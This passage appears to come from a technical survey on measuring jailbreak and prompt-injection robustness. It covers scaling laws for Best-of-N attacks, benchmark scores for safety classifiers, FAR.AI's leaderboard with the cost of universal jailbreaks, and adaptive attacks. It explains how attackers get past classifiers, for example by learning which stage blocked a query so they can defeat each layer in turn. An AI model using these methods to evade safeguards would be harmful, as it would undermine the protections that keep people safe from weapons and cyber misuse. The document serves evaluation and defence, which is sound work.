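Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 real attempts per request to establish the true rates, then gave SABER the results of only 100. Its predictions of ASR@1,000 were off by 1.66 points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the independence formula, was off by 12.04 points. Its estimates are too low because it assigns a zero success rate to any request with no successes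 in 100 attempts. In one case, the true ASR@1,000 was 75.2%, while SABER predicted 74.3% and the simpler method predicted 63.4%.

The value of a can matter more than the success rate of the first attempt. For two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini under the same judge, the fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% and 15%. The first attack has a = 0.16 and the second a = 0.37, so the second overtakes the first as attempts increase. After 1,000 attempts, the first had broken 75% of requests and the second 93%, so a tester who made only one attempt per request would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous.

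Feng and colleagues also turn the calculation around. Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts per request at which ASR reaches a chosen level τ:

Budget@τ = n × ((1 − ASR@n) ÷ (1 − τ))^(1/a)

This is close to what a developer wants to know because it directly estimates the number of attempts. In three cases with τ = 95% and 200 measured attempts per request, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223.

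Those targets were all close to the 200 attempts already made. Over longer distances the answer becomes very sensitive to a, which appears in the exponent as 1/a. Suppose that 25% of requests are unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Reaching 95% would take about 23 million attempts per request if a is 0.16, but about 3 million if a is 0.20. A small a means that success grows slowly with more attempts. (The paper states the reverse in one place, but its formula gives this result.)

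SABER has other limits:

- The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. Two failed, and one was marginal.
- The fitted values belong to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. A new attack needs a new fit.
- The number of requests matters. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts to spend, the most precise estimate of a came from spreading them over about 1,000 requests, with 10 attempts each.
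- The targets were two models without a separate classifier, and Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models.

Under a Beta distribution, every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues therefore offer an extension in which a share z of requests has p = 0, perhaps because a safety filter always stops them. ASR then levels off at 1 − z. A short test can't estimate z reliably, because a request that never breaks looks the same as one that breaks once in a million attempts.

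### Does the power law hold at larger budgets?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In its experiments, the exponent rose with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, and showed no sign of settling. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with a nearly log-normal one, meaning that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than under any fixed power law.

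To compare the log-normal and Beta distributions, Biroli attacked two small Qwen models with 400 harmful requests, fitted both distributions to results from up to 100 variants of each request, and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variants. Beyond the fitted range, the log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta predictions. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test predicts that too many requests will stay unbroken, and so understates the risk from a long attack. The forecasts from Hughes and colleagues and from SABER also tended to understate this risk.

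Halder and colleagues reported earlier that the power law changes to a much faster, exponential fall at large budgets. Biroli attributes this to small request sets. Once all but the hardest request has almost certainly broken, the average depends almost entirely on that request, which follows the independence formula. When Biroli used larger subsets of the 400 requests, the change occurred at larger budgets. A steep final drop in a published curve may therefore only reflect a lack of hard requests in the test set.

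The fitted numbers also depend on the judge. One automated judge marked 4.4% of the replies as harmful, and another marked 0.3% of the same replies. Human reviewers who did not know the verdicts found that only 14% of the first judge's positives were harmful, against 79% of the second's. The log-normal curve still predicted better than the Beta curve under the second, stricter judge, but the requests looked much harder to break. Up to 43 of the 400 requests never broke under the stricter labels, so the data give only a minimum difficulty for those.

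### A curve close to independence

Some attacks produce much steeper curves. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports success rates on 100 harmful requests for seven sampling budgets. The next table compares these rates with the independence formula at p = 5%, which is the measured rate for one sample. It also includes a Beta(3, 57) distribution, which has the same mean and roughly matches the measured rates.

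| Samples per request | Measured ASR | Independence, p = 5% | Beta(3, 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% | 50% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% | 66% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 95% |

The independence formula fits the measurements well up to 35 samples, then overestimates the success rate. At 100 samples it predicts that fewer than 1 request in 100 remains unbroken, but 4 did. The gap is small compared with the one for Beta(0.1, 9.9), because a = 3 describes a set with hardly any near-unbreakable requests. The 5% single-sample rate is based on only 5 successes in 100, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%, and the comparison can't show which curve is right.

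The target was Llama-2-13b-chat, an older chat model with no classifier in front of it. Rajput and Subramanyam used a safeguard model only to score the answers, not to block them. The table shows how quickly a 5% success rate can grow over repeated attempts when few requests are especially hard, but it gives no estimate for a model protected by a classifier.

### Attempts that repeat each other

All these curves treat attempts on the same request as separate chances. If a model always gives the same reply to the same text, sending one prompt 100 times counts as only one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a Best-of-N result is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the prompt or because the model or its defence behaves randomly. To check this, it recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. A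 value near 1 means that almost every attempt produced a new reply.

Hughes and colleagues found that both sources of variation affected success. Across three models, 500 altered versions of a request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 unchanged copies. Prompts that had already succeeded worked again only 15% to 46% of the time when resent, depending on the model, so chance in the model's replies also mattered.

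Distinct replies are necessary for independence but not sufficient. A classifier might flag 100 differently worded replies for the same reason, in which case the attacker would have learned about only one weakness.

A tester who has stored the results of many attempts can estimate ASR at smaller budgets without assuming a formula for p. If k of M stored attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of n includes at least one success is

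1 − C(M − k, n) ÷ C(M, n)

where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from M. With 5 successes in 1,000 attempts, a random 100 would include a success 41% of the time. This is exact for the stored attempts, however they came about, but it can't go beyond M.

### What zero successes show

Tests of strong classifiers often end without a single success. That does not show that p is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

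(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 failures the bound is about 0.3%.

This gives only limited reassurance. If p were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

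The bound also depends on what the tester wants to limit. Suppose that 50 attempts on each of 100 requests all fail:

- The average success rate across those requests is at most about 3/5,000, or 0.06%.
- The success rate for any one of them could be as high as about 3/50, or 6%, because only 50 attempts tested it.
- Among similar requests, up to about 3/100, or 3%, might break within 50 attempts, provided that the 100 were a random sample of what attackers would ask.

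None of these bounds holds if the attempts depend on each other. If 1,000 attempts are small variations on ten ideas, and the classifier catches or misses all the variations on an idea together, the test amounts to ten attempts and the bound is about 26%. Nor does the bound apply to attacks unlike those in the test. A thousand failures with typing changes give no limit on the success rate of a carefully planned conversation. (When a test finds one or a few successes, the tester needs a confidence interval for rare events instead.)

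Replacing the bound with p = 0 can make forecasts too low. Hughes and colleagues give this as one reason their predictions were too low, since their first method assumed that requests unbroken so far would stay unbroken. They then gave each of these requests a small, randomly chosen success rate, which reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the new forecasts were too high by 32 points for image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 26 for image attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Schaeffer and colleagues use only the number of requests whose success rate is too low to measure, and fit a distribution that puts the right share of requests in that range. This uses the data better, but the shape of the distribution inside the range is still an assumption.

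### When the attacker learns

An attacker who adapts to the target does not have a fixed p, or even a fixed distribution of p. The general formula gives each attempt its own chance of success:

ASR@n = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. It is constant in the independence formula. It falls in the Beta model because each failure makes it more likely that the request is hard. It can rise if the attacker learns from failures.

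Suppose an attacker starts with p = 0.01%. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, and a tester who extends the curve to 1,100 attempts would still predict about 10%. But if the attacker then discovers a method that works 5% of the time, the next 100 attempts raise the chance to over 99%, which the tester could not have predicted from the first 1,000 results.

Attackers can raise their ASR just by learning which known methods work. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), attackers had only weak methods to choose from. Those that learned from results which methods to favour reached an average ASR of about 50% across 15 models, compared with about 20% for one that kept choosing at random. Combining methods in a new way can also raise the ASR. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random alterations with a second known jailbreak method, they needed about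 28 times fewer attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match the ASR that the original attack had reached after 6,000. On Cygnet, revising the attack raised the ASR from 5% to 67% with the same budget, an increase that no curve fitted to the first version could have predicted.

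## Tests with fixed collections of attacks

In a static test, the testers choose all the prompts in advance, send the same ones to each classifier and count how many it flags. The attacker therefore has no chance to learn from earlier attempts. Sharma and colleagues' automated test of Anthropic's classifiers was static and used 10,000 prompts.

Static tests require few resources, and a developer can repeat one after every change to a classifier. They also make classifiers easy to compare, because each is tested on the same prompts. But a static test measures the detection rate for only one collection of attacks. A tester can use that rate to estimate how many attempts a classifier withstands only if the attacker keeps drawing from that collection.

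### Scores on public benchmarks

Most published scores for open classifiers, whose weights anyone can download, come from public benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI compares two new open classifiers with eight existing ones on seven benchmarks. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful prompts flagged):

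F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 90.9%. The best older classifier averaged 87.0%, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9%.

F1 depends on the proportion of test prompts that are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 92% if half the prompts are harmful, but 26% if one in 100 is. The two error rates don't depend on this proportion. The smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, the paper gives 4.7% and 7.7% in one table but 3.5% and 9.6% in another, so it is unclear which kind of error the extra size reduces.

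The developers modeled their training data on prompts from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks, but kept the test portions out. HaloGuard's biggest leads over its rivals were on two of those four. On PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, the smaller model missed 0.3% of harmful English prompts but flagged 22.1% of harmless ones. In Indic languages, it flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts.

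Benchmarks also contain labelling mistakes. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and attributed about half to wrong labels in the benchmark, such as "harmful" for a request for a joke about men. Correcting these labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. However, the developers judged the labels by their own rules and reviewed only the apparent errors, so any labelling mistakes in the classifier's favour stayed in the score.

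A classifier can get a respectable score without doing the job the benchmark is meant to test. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, trained a classifier to judge a model's responses. In their first training set, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. They gave it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. It classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, although its average F1 on six public benchmarks was 72.8%. After more training on responses built to correct this, its average F1 rose to 83.6%.

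### The same classifier on different tests

Llama Guard 3, Meta's open classifier with 8 billion parameters, appears in three comparisons by other groups. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tests ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen classifiers, including one built by the testers. The most recent independent comparison, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), sets four open classifiers to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

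| Test of Llama Guard 3 8B | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Young, all prompts | 2.7% | 21.8% |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, "Robust-clean" set | 2% | 57% |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, "Robust-in" set | 8% | 62% |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, "Robust-out" set | 1% | 34% |
| Karne, indirect wording | 1% | 15% |
| Karne, direct wording | 1% | 77% |
| Karne, blunt wording | 1% | 94% |

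The requests in the last three rows differ only in wording. Karne took 647 harmful requests and wrote each at three levels of bluntness, then had language models and people check that all three versions asked for the same thing. The other classifiers also flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. The share flagged rose from 40% to 99% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and from 59% to 76% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

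The guarded model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. The classifiers were therefore weakest on the requests that the model was most willing to answer. With direct wording, Gemma answered 11% of requests, and Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of all requests. If these failures were independent, about 2.5% of requests would get past both, but about 7% did, because Llama Guard 3 missed 65% of the requests that Gemma answered.

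When Karne held the total false positive rate at 1%, no pair of classifiers that blocked a request whenever either one flagged it did better than the best single classifier. Retraining worked better. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, the classifier caught 89% of the requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%.

The false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic, as Kramár and colleagues' results showed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied probes and other detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions, but it flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

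Tehabsim and colleagues also warn against relying on AUROC, a common summary score that needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. If 6% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack of one type and the other 94% score lower, the AUROC for that type is 0.94. That sounds good, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches none of those attacks.

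### Prompts unlike the training data

Young wrote 145 of the prompts for the test, mostly by placing harmful aims in business or research settings. Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The gap for Llama Guard 3 was 26 percentage points.

Those figures include harmless prompts, which made up about 38% of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts. Most classifiers allowed nearly all of the harmless public prompts. Young's totals can be used to estimate detection rates for the harmful prompts alone. The estimates below are ranges because it isn't known how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each classifier got right.

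| Classifier | Public harmful prompts detected | New harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | about 22% | 19–27% |

The three classifiers with the best public scores scored roughly 30 to 60 points lower on the new prompts, while Llama Guard 3 did about equally poorly on both sets. The high public scores may have come partly from training on the same prompts, though Young says the data can't prove this. It is also debatable whether some of the new prompts should be blocked. In one published example, someone claiming to be a supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a classifier could reasonably allow.

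*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for a detector from the company Protect AI, from a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data to an F1 of zero on 200 prompts described as unseen. The tests were small, and the testers were presenting a rival detector. The "unseen" prompts came from JailbreakBench, which Young counts as public. A prompt is new to a classifier if it wasn't in the training data, but developers often don't publish that data.

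### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The tests above cover classifiers on their own, but in June and July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran a static test on complete commercial systems. For this test, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. They adapted most of the published ones because companies often block exact copies of well-known prompts. Of the 67, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to it (such as a persona for the model), 17 change its form and 6 are scripted follow-up messages.

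The blocks combine into more than 100 million variants. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500. No variant changed in response to a model's replies.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that two outside experts each reviewed, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. Each variant went through up to three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

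1. The testers tried it on 8 requests and kept it if at least 4 succeeded.
2. They tried it on 24 other requests and again required success on at least half.
3. They ran it on all 72 requests in the domain. If it succeeded on at least 75%, they counted it as a universal jailbreak.

An attack counted as successful only if the reply satisfied three automated judges, which checked whether it complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained.

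| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The red-teamer's knowledge made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Someone with the same knowledge would need to try one or two variants on average to find a universal jailbreak, compared with about 16 for someone choosing at random. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages would be about 2 with that knowledge and about 56 at random.

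FAR.AI uses the test to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy safeguards that stop every known or easily discovered variant of these attacks from reliably getting usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can do this with publicly described defences that other companies already use. They treat failure as proof that a system's security is behind the state of the art, but not a pass as proof that it is secure.

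### What one universal jailbreak costs

The $58 and $278 figures are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Since an attacker may need only one, Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × correction for near-duplicates

Here, an attempt means testing one variant on one request. Timm and colleagues calculate the price per attempt from the number of tokens used and the company's prices.

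**Attempts per variant.** The imagined attacker first tries a variant on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. Otherwise the attacker continues to 103 requests, a sample large enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. If s is the average chance that a variant passes the first check, then

attempts per variant = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

With s = 10%, this is 17.5.

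**Variants tried.** Each variant has a weight w, which is its chance of passing the first check multiplied by its chance of then succeeding on at least 78 of the 103 requests. Timm and colleagues calculate the second chance from the measured success rate, adjusted so that 50% or less counts as 0% and 90% or more counts as 100%. The expected number of variants tried is the size of the pool divided by the sum of the weights. If 20 of 1,000 variants have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, the expected number is 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50. With 17.5 attempts per variant and an invented price of $0.04 per attempt, the search would cost 17.5 × 50 × $0.04 = $35.

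**Near-duplicates.** Twenty working jailbreaks may all rely on the same idea. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap ρ between two variants as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out blocks common to the whole pool. The correction adds up the overlaps between all pairs of variants, including each variant with itself, and gives more weight to those likely to work:

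correction = Σᵤ Σᵥ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ ÷ Σᵥ wᵥ²

For m equally reliable jailbreaks that all overlap by the same amount, ρ, the correction simplifies to 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 jailbreaks, it is 1 if they don't overlap, 2.9 if they overlap by 10% and 20 if they are identical. An overlap of 10% would raise the $35 to about $102.

This correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from the same pool would still expect to find one of the 20 after about 50 variants, however similar the 20 are. The correction makes more sense as a way to account for attackers whose own collections might not include the one idea that works.

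| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

Outside biology, an attacker who skipped the first check and tested every variant on 103 requests would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the other assumptions also altered the dollar figures but not the ranking. These estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

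When random search finds nothing, the weights add up to almost zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. Timm and colleagues then replace the sum with 3, the usual 95% bound for zero successes. For 1,000 variants, the attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. They conclude with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

The calculation puts a lower limit on the average cost, so an individual attacker could spend less. If 3 in 1,000 variants worked, an attacker would have a 5% chance of finding one that works within the first 17 and a 63% chance within the first 333. The $14,200 figure is the same for every combination of model and domain in which no jailbreak was found, although the models' prices differ, and Timm and colleagues don't explain why. The figure therefore can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder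 to break than Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Does finding none mean that a system is robust?

Timm and colleagues say that the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't guarantee security, but do indicate greater robustness against the common attacks in their standard. The same variants broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro many times, which supports the finding of greater robustness. A universal jailbreak could still exist, even among combinations of the 67 building blocks. With no successes in 1,000 random variants, up to about 0.3% of the 100 million variants, or 300,000, could still work.

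The test could also miss partial successes. A variant that worked on 3 of the first 8 requests in a domain would not advance, even though it would give an attacker the answers to those three requests.

The automated judges probably made the 75% bar harder to reach than intended. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the judges had wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology the judges missed a third of real successes, so a variant that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the bar. The misses can't be spread evenly, because the test did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. This problem probably matters less for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because people found no real successes among the 200 checked replies from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

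The result also doesn't show how much of the protection came from classifiers. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each system blocked the requests without a jailbreak before the model began to answer. Claude Fable 5's system blocked all of them in every domain. GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked at least 80% in biology and cyber but less than 3% in the chemical domain, where the testers also found no universal jailbreak. The model's own refusals or checks on its output must have stopped most of the chemical requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's system blocked almost every biology request and very few in the other domains, and biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for it. This suggests that an input classifier helped, but the test didn't include a version of Gemini without one for comparison.

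The leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so it gives no false positive rate. This matters most for Claude Fable 5, which was tested in July, before Anthropic's August update to the biology classifier. The biology result therefore applies to the earlier, stricter version.

The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that keep revising a prompt based on the target's responses, because running them for so many variants and requests would cost too much. They say these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the two systems in the main comparison that fit this description, so the leaderboard omits the attacks most likely to break them.

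## Tests with attackers that adapt to the classifier

An adaptive attack changes in response to the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most such attacks as a loop: propose candidates, score them by how the target responds, keep the most promising, and update the method for producing the next ones. In automated attacks, another language model usually writes the candidates. A person working by trial and error follows the same loop.

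### What a fixed collection can't measure

A developer can raise a classifier's score on a fixed set of attacks by training it on similar ones, even if it still fails on others. An adaptive attack tests whether someone can find those failures within a given budget.

Suppose an attack gets past a classifier only if it has three features, and a random rewording has a 1 in 20 chance of having each one. An attacker who has to get all three right at once needs 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell from the classifier's score when one feature is right, they can look for the features one at a time, which takes about 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 attempts. A fixed test with 1,000 random rewordings would find no successful attacks 88% of the time, so it would probably make the classifier look very strong.

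The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the target. A weak attacker's failure is little evidence that a strong one would fail too. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that an adaptive test can never prove a defence robust, and can only show that a determined attempt to break it failed.

### Twelve defences and four detectors

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had tested them with fixed attacks or general-purpose automated ones, and had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

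Four of the 12 defences are classifiers that look for prompt injections in the material a model reads. Three of them, Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers built on BERT, an older type of language model. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. The test used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office and travel tasks with software tools and comes across planted instructions. An attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and the model carried out the planted instruction.

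The search allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. After each query, the attacker saw whether the detector had flagged the text, along with the detector's confidence score, which customers of commercial systems mostly don't see. The table gives results for two guarded models, including the median number of queries up to the first success.

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro: one fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
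|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the detectors raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded as often with PromptGuard as with no detector. Nasr and colleagues left out some tasks that the Protect AI detector made impossible, so its higher figure doesn't mean that it helped the attacker. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

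The medians understate the effort needed because they leave out every scenario in which the search failed. With PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios, so the median over all scenarios would be above 800 queries rather than 82. But the search ran only once per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs would succeed in more scenarios.

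PIGuard withstood the attacks best, but it produced many false positives. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a detector, 72% with PromptGuard, 59% with Model Armor, and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the detectors would offer any protection at a false positive rate that users would accept.

Attackers also did better when they knew how a defence worked. MELON, another of the 12, runs the model a second time to check whether hidden instructions influenced it. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker had full details. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker's score stayed low at first, then rose quickly after a few partial successes, so a forecast based on the early attempts would not have predicted the rise.

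Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants attempted, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. However, the participants got credit for a scenario if any one of them succeeded, whereas the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

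The competition also shows why success rates per submission can mislead. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. PromptGuard probably didn't make the attack easier. The prizes rewarded the shortest working prompt, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations, which may have raised the rate.

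Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful but limited. They are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attacks, but adding more detectors did not stop adaptive attacks. The study reports query counts, but it was designed to test whether the defences could be broken, not to measure how much effort that took. The counts also come from prompt-injection detectors, three of them very small, so they don't provide an estimate of how many attempts the larger classifiers that screen for weapons or cyberattack requests would withstand.

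### Several classifiers in a row

An attack that must pass an input classifier, the model's own training and an output classifier seems to have more chances to fail. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such layers withstand an attack designed for them. McKenzie and colleagues put two classifiers around Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Both classifiers were copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, given instructions and examples but no special training. The thresholds were set so that the system refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate McKenzie and colleagues call impractically high for most uses, so the test favoured the defence.

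On a set of clearly harmful requests, with 40 rewordings per request, the new attack succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for PAP, the strongest of three existing attacks. Only replies with the highest possible harm score counted as successes. The 71% figure is for the best of four finished versions of the new attack.

The attacker saw only whether the system had blocked each query and which stage had blocked it, not any scores. Knowing the stage lets an attacker work on one barrier at a time, so the effort needed to pass them adds up instead of multiplying. Developing the attack still took 507 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The published settings imply at least 300,000 queries for the input classifier alone, so "71% within 40 attempts" describes only the end of the search.

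McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a substitute system, then used it on the real target. It succeeded on 33% of requests, again with 40 rewordings each, and took 15 hours of computing to develop. A real outsider might do worse, because the researchers chose the final version by checking candidates against the target's separate classifiers.

The result may not carry over to newer commercial systems. The output classifier in this test saw only complete responses, whereas Anthropic's classifiers score a response while it is being generated. McKenzie and colleagues say that their transferred attack would not work against such classifiers. They also didn't test an exchange classifier. However, they report finding weaknesses in the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. To make such attacks harder, they recommend making all refusals look the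 same and passing every query through all stages, so that neither the refusal nor its timing shows which stage caused it.

### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

A larger study of newer models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests, then added Fable 5.1 in a later round. Five models from different companies judged each apparent success, which counted only if at least four classified the reply as harmful.

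Like PAIR, TAP adapts to the model's replies, but it develops several rewordings of a request at once, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. Here it ran for up to three steps. PAP rewords requests persuasively but doesn't use the model's replies. The last row of the table covers six fixed ways of disguising a request.

| Attack | Adapts to replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
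| TAP | Yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | Yes | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| PAP | No | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

TAP's success rate per request on Opus 4.8 was at least eight times that of the fixed disguises. The disguises succeeded 80 times, so they broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Their reported rate of 0.17% is about a fiftieth of TAP's, but it counts each of the six disguises separately, while a TAP attempt is a whole search on one request. On Fable 5.1, feedback made little difference, since PAP's success rate was within about a percentage point of TAP's.

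Several differences limit comparisons between the models:

- **The attacker.** Franco used one open model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1. Some of Fable 5.1's higher success rates may therefore come from a better attacker.
- **The scale.** The PAIR tests covered 38 of 55 types of request for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 faced only TAP and PAP.
- **The judges.** With TAP and PAP combined, the rates were 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. If all five judges had to agree, they fell to 1.4%, 0.8% and 4.1%. If one was enough, Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, at 10.4%. People checked only small samples of the verdicts.

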